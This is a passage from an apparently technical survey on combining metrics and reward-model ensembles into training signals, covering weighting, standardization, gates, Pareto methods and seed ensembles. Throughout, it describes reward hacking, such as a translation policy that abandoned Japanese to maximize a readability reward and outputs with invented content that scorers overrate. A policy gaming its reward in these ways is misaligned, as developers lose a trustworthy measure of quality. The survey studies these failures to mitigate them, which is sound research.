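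If two metrics have independent errors with variances of 1 and 4, weighting them equally gives a combined error variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than using the better metric alone. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8, which is lower than either metric's own variance. These weights are inversely proportional to the error variances, a rule that Bates and Granger proposed for economic forecasts in 1969.

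Correlation between the two metrics' errors makes the weaker metric less useful. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the weaker metric is zero. Above 0.5 it is negative, which would reward a policy for scoring badly on that metric. In general, the weaker metric should get a positive weight only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger, which is 1/2 here. A crude metric can therefore be worth adding if its errors differ from those of the main metric, while a slightly worse copy of the main metric may not be.

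Good weights are harder to find than this arithmetic suggests. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), estimates of the correlations between forecasters' errors are often so noisy that methods that ignore the correlations do better. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined 33 reward models and LLM judges to pick correct answers, mostly in mathematics and science. The scorers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Weights learned from full labels beat the plain mean by up to 11.2 points, but those labels included the correct answers to the test questions. With labels for only 1 percent of the data, accuracy fell by 20.1 percent on average.

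*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a similar problem when language models vote on answers. Across all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard benchmark, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. Diversity helped when the models had similar accuracy. Groups with an error correlation of 0.42 beat repeated samples from the single best model, whose errors had a correlation of 0.80, by 2.7 points on average.

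An older translation experiment suggests that accuracy on ordinary text may be the wrong way to judge a weak metric. Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023), in *BLEU Meets COMET*, combined BLEU, chrF and COMET with weights tuned on human ratings. On new MQM ratings, the combination reached a rank correlation of 0.317, slightly below COMET alone at 0.321, while BLEU and chrF alone reached 0.150 and 0.176. On translations with one inserted mistake each, the combination scored 0.903 and COMET 0.875, although BLEU and chrF alone were again far worse. The lexical metrics were sensitive to wrong numbers and names that COMET tended to miss. The result on inserted mistakes is probably more relevant to reward gaming, because a policy under optimization will drift towards whatever its reward misses, though these mistakes were chosen by people and not found by a policy.

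### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

It would be convenient if the scorers themselves gave a warning. When they disagree about an output, at least one of them must be wrong, so a developer might trust the reward wherever they agree. But disagreement measures only the part of the error that averaging already reduces. With equal error variances and equal offsets, the expected squared distance of the scorers from their mean is

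s²(1 − r)(J − 1)/J.

For four scorers with s² = 1, disagreement is 0.19 at r = 0.75 and 0.675 at r = 0.1. The ensemble at r = 0.75 shows less disagreement even though its mean is less reliable. In both cases, disagreement and the variance of the mean's error add up to s², so we could calculate that variance from disagreement if we knew s². But that requires knowing how far a scorer is from the true quality, which is the missing information.

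Afrin and Shihab prove that no other statistic computed from the scores can fill the gap. Let q be the true quality of an output and eⱼ the error of scorer j. Choose any function h of the source and output that averages zero over ordinary outputs. Now suppose that the true quality is q + h and that each scorer's error is eⱼ − h. Every score stays the same, because

(q + h) + (eⱼ − h) = q + eⱼ.

The differences between scorers also stay the same, yet the error of their mean has changed by h. Since h was arbitrary, the scores are compatible with any shared error. For example, if h is negative for long answers, it could be that long answers really are better in the first case, and that every scorer has the same length bias in the second. Collecting more scores would not distinguish the two cases.

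Extra assumptions can get around the limit. Without any correct labels, *CARE* (2026) separates quality from influences shared by several LLM judges, but only if the scores have a particular structure. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) estimates a model's error from unlabelled data under certain conditional independence assumptions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues similarly estimate weights without full labels by assuming that the scorers' verdicts are independent given whether the answer is correct. A shared length bias violates this assumption.

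The alternative is an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings or a checkable answer, but noise in that measure looks like an error that all the scorers share. If the measure rates an output too low, every scorer seems to have rated it too high. In one simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the error in the scorers' mean had a true variance of 0.625, but comparing the mean with an outside measure whose own noise had variance 1 gave an estimate of 1.626. Using two outside measures with independent noise brought the estimate back to 0.623. Real measures may not work as well. Two reward models from different developers had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they could not both be good stand-ins for quality on the open-ended prompts.

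### Correlations on ordinary outputs

Even with a good outside measure, an estimate of r can mislead if it pools outputs from different sources. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 graded four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the highest-scoring answer achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have. The overall correlation came largely from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Pooling can distort error correlations in a similar way, because it mixes harmless offsets with errors that a policy can exploit.

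Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often all the scorers fail together. Suppose three scorers each misjudge half of all outputs, and the first two err independently. If the third errs when exactly one of the other two does, and only then, the three never all fail together. If it instead errs only when both or neither of the others do, all three fail on a quarter of outputs. Every pairwise correlation is zero in both cases. Chen proves the general point and gives a measured example in which 67 language models all failed on 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted about 2 percent. The measured figure rests on only 17 problems.

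The more serious problem is that optimization changes the outputs. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when a proxy reward correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some initial policy, but optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. In a traffic simulation, average speed correlated with shorter commutes as long as the cars drove roughly as humans do, but the correlation broke down when a policy optimized speed. Similarly, the correlation between two scorers' errors is not guaranteed to stay the same under optimization.

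A large error shared by all the scorers may be hard to detect in ordinary outputs. In a constructed example, four scorers have independent errors of variance 1, except that all four overrate one rare kind of output by 10 points. If one in 10,000 ordinary outputs is of this kind, the error correlation r rises only from zero to about 0.01, and a sample of 1,000 outputs will most likely contain none. The ensemble therefore looks almost ideal under the variance formula. Yet a search through 10,000 candidates has a 63 percent chance of including such an output, and reinforcement learning can make it the policy's usual answer.

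The change can go in either direction. Two scorers that usually agree may also disagree on the output a policy exploits, as BLEURT and BERTScore did on the hotel review. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing a policy for moving away from its starting point, and prove that a strong enough penalty of the right kind protects the true reward. Such a penalty also keeps the policy closer to the outputs used to measure the correlations.

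### An audit of five judges

Afrin and Shihab tested the theory on five trained reward models, three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. They formed all 31 possible ensembles, from single models to the full five. SmolLM2, a very small model with 360 million parameters, wrote up to 32 candidate answers for each of 320 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers. The researchers used 120 problems to fit the combination rules, 80 to estimate error variances and the remaining 120 for the test.

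Ensembling helped, mainly by reducing score inflation. Compared with the average single judge, the mean of all five reduced the overstatement of the selected answer's score by 0.107 (95 percent interval 0.080 to 0.139) and raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points (0.3 to 5.8). Earlier experiments with reward-model ensembles also found that averaging reduces overoptimization without eliminating it.

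They also compared the plain mean with five other rules, including the lowest score, weights based on error covariances, and CARE. None clearly selected better answers than the mean. With all five judges and 32 candidates, the mean picked a correct answer for 12 of the 120 test problems (10.0 percent), the best single judge for 9 (7.5 percent), and the most successful rules for 13 (10.8 percent). These counts are so small that the test could hardly have detected a moderate advantage. A perfect selector would have reached 36.7 percent. However, the best single judge inflated scores by 0.104 more than the mean did.

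In an earlier run, which measured errors against a separate reward model instead of correct answers, four judges built on three base models had an effective number of only about 1.5. Noise in the reward model may have made this number too low, for the reason given above. Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee that does not need Gaussian-like tails, but with 80 problems to estimate the variance, it was too loose to be useful. They calculate that a useful version would take about 100,000 pairs of answers.

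The audit does not show whether mixing families helps. Afrin and Shihab report no comparison between ensembles built on the same base model and ensembles built on different ones, and both two-judge ensembles in the earlier run paired DeBERTa models. All five judges are trained reward models, so no ensemble contained a lexical metric, a quality estimator or a prompted LLM judge. The generator rarely solved a problem, and the main test used the combined score only to select among its answers, not to train it.

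## How can several scores be combined into one training signal?

The rules that Afrin and Shihab compared only had to choose among finished answers. The choice of rule matters more when a policy trains on the combined score, because it can learn to produce outputs that some metrics overrate and others don't. Suppose a policy writes three translations of one sentence, and a QE model, a lexical metric and an LLM judge score them from 0 to 1:

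| Translation | QE | Lexical | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

A is a good translation. B is an exploit, fluent text with invented content that both the QE model and the judge overrate. C is correct but stiff, and stays close to the reference.

### Seven rules and three candidates

| Rule | How it scores a candidate | Winner | Main weakness |
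|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁ × QE + w₂ × lexical + w₃ × judge | B, with equal weights | High scores can pay for a very low one |
| Standardized sum | Sum of (score − mean) / standard deviation, taken metric by metric | B | Magnifies tiny differences on a metric that barely varies |
| Average rank | Mean of its places on the three metrics; lowest wins | B | Ignores the size of the gaps |
| Worst rank | Its poorest place on any metric; lowest wins | A | One bad metric can veto a good output |
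| Minimum | The lowest of its three scores | C | The metric with the harshest scale decides |
| Hard gate | The sum if lexical ≥ 0.30, otherwise 0 | A | Needs a well-placed threshold |
| Constraint | QE, provided that lexical ≥ 0.30 and judge ≥ 0.60 | A | Needs a floor for every other metric |

With all weights set to 1, the sums are 2.15 for B, 2.10 for A and 1.90 for C. In a sum, high scores on some metrics can always make up for a low score on another, and the weights determine by how much. If the weights for QE and the judge stay at 1, A wins when the lexical weight is between about 1.14 and 3, and C wins above 3. A developer who already knows that B is an exploit can set the lexical weight to 2. But an output with a lexical score of 0.35 and scores of 1.00 from both QE and the judge would then beat A by 2.70 to 2.60, whether or not it is a good translation.

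An average rank avoids the problem of unequal scales because it uses only the order of the candidates on each metric. A comes second three times, for an average of 2. B comes first, last and first, so it wins with an average of 1.67. B would win with any lexical score from 0 to 0.49. Ranks also depend on which other candidates are present. Adding two translations that are slightly worse than A on every metric moves B from third to fifth on the lexical metric and raises its average to 2.33. A then wins, although nobody would choose either of the new candidates.

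Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used average ranks to choose among 128 candidate translations, with good results in human evaluation. They also define versions that use the median rank, the worst rank and the 75th percentile of the ranks. Using the median would select B here, because two of the three metrics rank it first. Using the worst rank would select A, since B and C each come last on at least one metric. The worst-rank version guards against an exploit if even one metric ranks it low, but one unreliable metric can also rule out a good translation. With a dozen metrics, almost every candidate does badly on at least one. The 75th percentile is a compromise that tolerates a few bad ranks.

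The minimum chooses C, but only because C has the highest lexical score. The lexical score is the lowest of the three for every candidate, so the other two metrics have no effect. The same thing can easily happen with real metrics. In the data of Kovacs and colleagues, ordinary translations averaged 85 out of 100 on COMET-22 and 57 on chrF, so a minimum of the two would usually be chrF. Standardizing the scores first makes A the winner, because its lowest standardized score is −0.12, compared with −1.16 for C and −1.38 for B.

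When scores are pass-or-fail, taking their minimum means a response must pass every check to earn the reward. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a reward of min(format, length, diversity), where each part is 0 or 1. If every output in a group fails, this kind of reward gives GRPO no training signal, because each output's reward equals the group's mean.

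A hard gate does the same for one requirement and leaves the rest of the reward unchanged. He and colleagues used gates for length and language. In the example, a lexical floor above 0.15 and up to 0.50 removes B, so A wins. A floor of 0.55 also removes A. The right floor may vary between sentences, because lexical scores depend on how many acceptable translations a sentence has. A gate also encourages outputs that only just pass it. For example, a candidate with scores of 1.00, 0.31 and 1.00 clears the floor of 0.30 and has a higher sum than A.

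None of these rules can establish that B is an exploit, because an excellent translation that shares few words with the reference could get the same three scores. In that case, the sum would give the right result and the minimum would not. By picking a rule, a developer decides in advance which metric to trust when the scores conflict.

### Which metric dominates a sum?

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a metric influences training only to the extent that its scores vary among outputs for the same source. Putting all the metrics on a scale from 0 to 1 therefore does not give them equal influence. If COMET scores in a group range from 0.84 to 0.86 and chrF scores from 0.40 to 0.70, the differences in an equal-weight sum come almost entirely from chrF.

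Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, turned this into a formula. The advantage is the summed reward, shifted and rescaled, so each reward has the same correlation with the advantage as with the sum. The covariance of reward i with the sum is the reward's own variance σᵢ² plus its covariances with the other rewards. Dividing by the two standard deviations, with σ for that of the sum, gives

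correlation of reward i with the advantage = (σᵢ² + covariances with the other rewards) / (σ × σᵢ).

For uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with their sum is σᵢ/σ, where σᵢ is the reward's standard deviation and σ is the sum's. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The policy will learn mostly from the reward with the larger standard deviation and little from the other. These correlations are exact only for very large groups.

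Their remedy is to standardize each reward within the group and only then add them up:

advantage of output i = Σₖ (score of i on metric k − group mean of metric k) / group standard deviation of metric k.

With K uncorrelated rewards, each now has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 when there are two rewards. Multiplying a metric by a positive constant no longer changes the advantage.

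Ichihara and colleagues tested this on English-to-Japanese translation with two rewards, BLEURT for accuracy and jReadability, a formula for how easy a Japanese text is to read. They trained three models of about 3 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, which had no part in the training, compared the results with the original model's translations. These are the figures for Llama 3.2:

| Version of Llama | BLEURT | Readability | Judge prefers it to the original |
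|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO on the sum | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO on the sum, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| Rewards standardized separately | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Readability scores varied more than BLEURT scores, so they had more influence on the sum. The policy first avoided difficult Japanese words, then stopped using Japanese altogether. One output, a simplified English sentence, scored 0.99 for readability and still scored 0.57 on BLEURT. When the two scores were standardized separately before being added, the model kept translating.

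Separate standardization also had the highest preference rate for the other two models and in the English-to-Chinese tests. But the scores alone don't easily explain the judge's preferences. Training barely changed Qwen2.5's BLEURT and readability scores, yet the judge preferred the trained model to the original in 88.8 percent of comparisons. Either there was a real improvement that the rounded averages don't show, or the judge was responding to something neither reward measured. No human ratings were available to settle this.

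*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a method from NVIDIA, uses the same formula and adds one step. It standardizes each reward within its group, adds the results, and then standardizes the total across the whole training batch so that updates do not grow with the number of rewards. The paper's argument is more about lost information than variance. Suppose a policy writes two outputs, and each is scored on two rewards that can be 0 or 1. If the first output earns 0 points, the second may earn 1 or 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases (with the sample standard deviation the paper uses), although earning both rewards is better than earning one. Standardizing each reward separately and adding the results gives ±0.71 for one point and ±1.41 for two.

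*BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, makes the argument more generally. GRPO on a sum gives the same advantage to outputs with equal sums, whatever mixture of scores produced them, while standardizing each score separately usually gives them different advantages. One exception is an example that Liu and colleagues offer in support of the argument, in which three outputs score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The second reward is exactly 1 minus the first, so the standardized scores cancel and all three advantages are zero, as they are under GRPO. Liu and colleagues say incorrectly that their method gives non-zero advantages here.

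In the paper's tests on tool use, mathematics and code, standardizing each score separately generally worked better than standardizing their sum. A small model trained to call software tools reached an average accuracy of 32.8 percent instead of 30.2, and produced the required format 80.7 percent of the time instead of 76.3. On a hard mathematics benchmark, with one reward for correct answers and one for short ones, the smallest model scored 29.4 percent instead of 23.1. It had scored 29.8 percent before training, so separate standardization mainly prevented a loss of accuracy, though the model's answers became much shorter. Removing the division by the standard deviation, a common and simpler fix, left the tool-calling model unable to produce the required format.

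Other projects also use this method, including *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to convert symbolic music into programs. Its stated reason is the same: components with high variance can dominate a sum.

None of this by itself makes a mixed reward harder to game. In the three-candidate example, the plain sum gives B an advantage of 0.93 and A an advantage of 0.46. Standardizing each metric separately (and rescaling to the same spread) changes B's advantage to 1.12 and A's to 0.19. The lexical score varied most in this group, so standardizing reduced the influence of the only metric that caught the exploit. Giving every metric equal influence helps when the reliable metric previously had too little, but hurts when it had the most.

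Standardizing each metric separately can also amplify noise. Suppose two outputs have judge scores of 0.90 and 0.30 and COMET scores of 0.840 and 0.841. The sum of the raw scores clearly favours the first output. After separate standardization, the first output gets +1 for its judge score and −1 for its COMET score, and the second gets the reverse. Both advantages are therefore zero, because the meaningless COMET difference of 0.001 now counts as much as the judge difference of 0.6.

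*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) used an older method that avoids this, standardizing each reward with a running mean and standard deviation before adding the rewards together. Dividing by a long-run standard deviation still corrects for unequal scales, but it keeps small differences small when a metric hardly varies within one group.

### Fitting the weights to human ratings

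A developer can search for the weights that best reproduce human judgments instead of weighting every metric equally. *MetaMetrics* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2024) rescales all scores to between 0 and 1, then searches for the weights that give the combined score the highest rank correlation with human ratings. It uses Bayesian optimization, which tries some sets of weights, fits a statistical model that predicts the correlation for untried sets, and next tries sets where the prediction is high or very uncertain. A second version replaces the weighted sum with boosted decision trees, which can learn rules such as ignoring one metric when another is low.

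For translation, they fitted the combinations on MQM ratings from 2020 to 2022 and tested them on 2023 data. The table shows the average correlation with human ratings for those that use a reference.

| Combination | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.824 |
| Weighted average used as a baseline | 0.827 |
| Weights from Bayesian optimization | 0.819 |
| Boosted trees | 0.825 |
| XCOMET ensemble, the best single entry | 0.825 |

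On this average, neither version of Winata and colleagues' metric beats the simple weighted baseline, although they say it beats all the baselines. The optimized weights do worse than no weighting, as often happens with combined economic forecasts.

Fitting helped more when the metrics differed in quality. On summaries, a plain average of older metrics such as BLEU and BERTScore correlated with human ratings at 0.151, and boosted trees raised the correlation to 0.210. Choosing a good metric mattered far more than the weights. A GPT-4 judge alone reached 0.422, and adding it to the trees brought their correlation to 0.447.

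The fitted weights have a further problem when used to train a policy, because they were fitted to ordinary outputs. Bayesian optimization often dropped one of two highly correlated metrics, such as two variants of ROUGE, which is sensible for evaluation and usually harmless. But it would also give little weight to a metric that adds nothing on ordinary translations, even if that metric were the only one to catch an exploit like B. The boosted trees could learn to discount a high QE score when the lexical score is very low if the human-rated data contained enough translations like B. It probably doesn't, because such data comes mostly from competent translation systems.

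### Floors, gates and stopping points

Adjusting reward weights gives only weak control when one reward is much easier to earn than another. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (word pieces). The model quickly learned to keep its answers short, but they became somewhat less accurate. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and answers clearly became longer again only at 0.25.

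A gate worked better. They replaced the length reward with one that a short answer earns only if it is also correct. In general form:

conditioned reward = reward k if reward l ≥ t, otherwise 0.

On the hard mathematics benchmark, accuracy with separate standardization rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. After that, changing the weights had the expected gradual effect. In translation, the equivalent would be to count the judge's style score only when a translation passes an accuracy test. The comparison is imperfect because a mathematics answer can be checked, while any test of a translation's accuracy would be another metric that a policy might game.

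In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used thresholds for a different purpose, to stop each reward from rising past the point where it stops being informative. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward was METEOR, a lexical metric that also accepts synonyms. The other came from a classifier that checked whether the line had the same intent as the reference line, such as asking a question or giving information.

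They first trained on each reward alone, without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Both times, the evaluation score rose and then fell as the reward kept growing. A reward's value at that peak is its proxy point. They then fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both rewards together, and it peaked at a different pair of values. They attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards, which means that training on one also moves the other. A policy may therefore reach the useful limit of a mixture earlier or later than the separate proxy points suggest. Thresholds from the joint surface also gave better results than the separate proxy points. The experiment shows that developers should look for the limits jointly, but not how strongly correlation shifts them, because it covered only one pair of rewards and did not vary their correlation.

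Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring METEOR to be 0.23 and the intent score 0.48. Training maximizes

closeness to the original model + μ₁ × (METEOR − 0.23) + μ₂ × (intent − 0.48),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are weights that change during training. While a score is below its target, its weight grows. Once the score is above the target, the weight shrinks and can become negative, which pushes the score back down. The method is therefore a weighted sum that adjusts its own weights. A variant that treats the targets as floors, and so never penalizes a score for being too high, did nearly as well. Maximizing the sum of the rewards under a ceiling for each worked less well, apparently because the weights kept swinging back and forth.

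Both better methods beat ordinary PPO with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues gave PPO the best weights from ten trial runs. The advantage also held when they trained three times as long. The targets had to be fairly accurate, since setting them 10 percent higher or lower gave worse final results. To avoid the extra runs, they also tried a search that adjusts the targets within a single run by repeatedly checking the evaluation score, and this worked well.

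That evaluation score is the weak part of the study. It averages BLEU and two similar metrics with three measures of diversity, one of which is the length of the longest output. The researchers chose these measures because the score rises and then falls when either reward is optimized, not because it matches human opinion. The method needs a trustworthy measure of quality to find the targets. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single learned reward model and also relied on a separate measure to find the target, in this case a stronger "gold" model.

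This kind of constraint also applies to a policy's average score, not to each output. Suppose the policy must keep its average lexical score above 0.30 and its average judge score above 0.60 while it maximizes QE. Always writing A gives a QE score of 0.80. Writing B half the time and C the other half gives a lexical average of 0.375, a judge average of 0.825 and a QE average of 0.825. The mixture meets both constraints and has a higher QE score than A, even though half of its translations are exploits. A gate on each output would rule out this mixture.

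### Pareto methods

The rules so far either combine several scores into one or fix limits in advance. Pareto methods postpone these choices. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Candidates that no other candidate dominates are Pareto-optimal, and together they form the Pareto front.

A weighted sum with positive weights always selects a point on the Pareto front, because any point that dominated the winner would have a higher sum. But it cannot select every point on the front. For example, three candidates that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two metrics are all Pareto-optimal, because none dominates another. With weights of w and 1 − w, their sums are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the balanced candidate never wins.

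Other rules can select it. Taking the minimum score does so, with 0.45 against 0 for both alternatives. An equally weighted sum of square roots also selects it, with 0.67 against 0.5 for both, because a square root makes the first few points on a metric worth more than the last few. In the translation example, the sum of the square roots of the three scores is highest for A, at 2.50 against 2.39 for B and C. But the square root is only one possible power, and there is no way to know in advance which power is right.

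Duh, Sudoh and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Translate with Multiple Objectives*, built a training method on the front. The translation systems of the time ranked candidates with a handful of adjustable weights on features such as the fluency of the output. For each source sentence, their procedure

1. generates the 50 best candidates under the current weights,
2. scores them on all the metrics,
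3. gives those on the Pareto front a label of 1 and the others a lower label, and
4. adjusts the weights so that the system ranks the labelled front above the rest.

After 20 rounds, the developer gets the set of Pareto-optimal weight settings and chooses one by comparing their scores. This is easier than deciding beforehand how many points of one metric are worth a point of another.

Duh and colleagues compared the Pareto method with tuning on five linear mixtures. One experiment used English-to-Japanese translation with BLEU and RIBES, a metric that measures word order, and another used Chinese-to-English with BLEU and an edit-distance metric. The Pareto method generally reached better combinations of scores, and it produced a higher RIBES score (0.685) than tuning on RIBES alone (0.68). Small changes in word order can make RIBES jump, and direct tuning got stuck by the third round, while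 the two-metric method could continue through a temporary drop. The differences are small and come from the development data used for tuning, and the study collected no human ratings. All the metrics were lexical, so the results cannot show whether mixing metric families helps.

A developer may not want to choose a single point on the Pareto front. *Multi-Metric Optimization Using Ensemble Tuning*, by Sankaran, Sarkar and Duh, combines several Pareto-optimal systems into one translation ensemble.

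Modern policies have billions of weights, and methods for them work on either the training updates or the trained models. PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes the updates. Each metric has a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's weights raises that metric fastest. If two gradients g₁ and g₂ point in partly opposite directions, so that their dot product is negative, PCGrad removes the conflicting part of each:

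new g₁ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) × g₂,

and the same for g₂ with the roles exchanged. Let g₁ be (1, 0) and g₂ be (−1, 1). Their sum is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to g₁, so the first metric would not improve at all. PCGrad changes the gradients to (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Their sum, (0.5, 1.5), improves both metrics.

With two metrics, a small enough step along PCGrad's combined direction never lowers either score, but this isn't guaranteed with three or more. Applied to B, PCGrad would remove the parts of the QE and judge gradients that lower the lexical score, which is useful protection. But when all the metrics reward the same exploit, their gradients don't conflict, and PCGrad changes nothing. Researchers have tried both PCGrad and a minimum reward for summarization.

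Rewarded soups, a method that Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2023, combines finished models. It starts with several copies of one model, trains each copy on a different reward, and then averages their weights:

combined weights = λ × weights of copy 1 + (1 − λ) × weights of copy 2.

Different values of λ give different compromises between the rewards, and a developer can try many of them without further training. The copies all start from the same model because they must stay similar enough for their average to be a sensible model. Each copy trains on a single metric, so no other metric penalizes its exploits during training. Averaging the copies afterwards may weaken an exploit that only one of them has learned.

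The quality of a Pareto front depends on the metrics that define it. A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal because each beats each of the others on at least one metric. A candidate with the single highest score on any metric is always on the front, even if that score comes from an exploit, because nothing can dominate it. Adding metrics doesn't help, since a new metric can remove a candidate from the front only if another candidate ties with it on all the old ones.

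Duh and colleagues suggest a way to limit this problem when developers know roughly which trades are acceptable. If losing one BLEU point is worthwhile only for a gain of at least three RIBES points, they replace RIBES as the second objective with a mixture of ¾ BLEU and ¼ RIBES. In the translation example, the first objective could be the lexical score, and the second an equal mixture of the lexical score and the average of QE and the judge. This gives (0.50, 0.65) for A, (0.15, 0.575) for B and (0.60, 0.625) for C. A now dominates B, while A and C both stay on the front. The choice of mixture again reflects how much the developer trusts the lexical metric.

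The Llama model that Ichihara and colleagues trained on the plain sum is a real case like B. It had stopped writing Japanese and had the lowest BLEURT score of the four versions, but it is Pareto-optimal because it also had the highest readability score.

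## How much do ensembles of the same kind of reward model help?

A simpler alternative to combining different kinds of metrics is an ensemble of reward models that differ only in their random seed. A developer who has trained one reward model can train four more with the same code and data, and all five will be about equally accurate. Combining different kinds of metrics is worth the extra effort only if it works better than this simpler ensemble. Most experiments on ensembles of the same kind of reward model concern chat assistants and summarization, not translation.

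### Five near-copies of one reward model

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton with open models. A gold model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and smaller proxies, most of them with 44 million parameters, were trained on its choices. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds. The seed changed only the order of the data and the starting values of the last layer, which outputs the score. In a second condition, they flipped a quarter of the gold model's choices to roughly match how often human raters disagree with one another.

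They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and

mean − λ × variance of the five scores,

which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization. Suppose one answer scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and another scores 1.8 from all five proxies. The mean favours the first answer by 2.0 to 1.8. The lowest scores are 1 and 1.8, and with λ = 0.5 the penalized means are 0 and 1.8, so both of these conservative rules choose the second answer.

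In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30 percent over single proxies when the labels were correct, and by about 75 percent when they were noisy. These percentages depend on the zero point of the gold model's scale, and the win rates are more modest. With noisy labels, the answers chosen by the ensembles beat those chosen by single proxies on about 58 percent of prompts, whichever rule combined the scores. But the mean, unlike the conservative rules, still overoptimized in this condition.

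The rules differed more under PPO. With noisy labels and the largest proxies (1.3 billion parameters), policies trained on the mean beat those trained on single proxies 56 percent of the time, and policies trained with the variance penalty beat them 63 percent. With the smallest proxies, the mean hardly helped (51 percent). The conservative rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a small added penalty, weighted at 0.01, for moving away from the original policy. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which also limited real improvement.

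The variance among the five scores helps explain this difference. With noisy labels, it increased about 2.5 times during training on the mean score, but only about 20 percent with the variance penalty. Without the penalty, the policy moved toward answers that some proxies overrated and others did not. Conservative rules can catch this kind of error, but not errors that all five proxies share.

The experiment could easily miss shared errors, because the gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results. The flipped labels were also random, whereas human raters often share a bias. One published example is a question about which airport is closest to Seattle. The policy trained on a single proxy keeps repeating that the airport is a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty repeats itself less but places the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is much closer and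 to the south. Small models often generate false claims, so the ensemble may not have caused this one, but it did not prevent it.

### Seeds before and after pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, asked whether it matters when the members of an ensemble begin to differ. They pretrained T5, an older Google language model, five times at each of three sizes. For each task, they fine-tuned every copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. A fine-tune ensemble contains five models from one pretraining run, while a pretrain ensemble contains one model from each of the five runs, which also used different samples of the pretraining text.

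Two of the three tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between replies from a chat assistant. The third task was to summarize news articles accurately. Its reward came from an entailment model, which estimates whether the article supports the summary.

The 25 models for a task were almost equally accurate on ordinary data. At 3 billion parameters, they agreed with the human preference between Reddit summaries 71.4 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one only 43 percent of the time if they shared a pretraining run, and 26 percent if they did not.

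Selecting the best of 64 summaries raised the selecting model's average score from 0.67 to 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run gave the selected summaries 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. Models that shared the selector's pretraining therefore detected less than half as much inflation as the others (0.25 points against 0.53). This is direct evidence that reward models inherit shared errors from pretraining.

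The ensembles' results fit this finding. The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored the selected output higher than one from the original policy. The ensembles average their members' scores, and each output is selected from 64 summaries or 32 replies.

| Task and size of reward model | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
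| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

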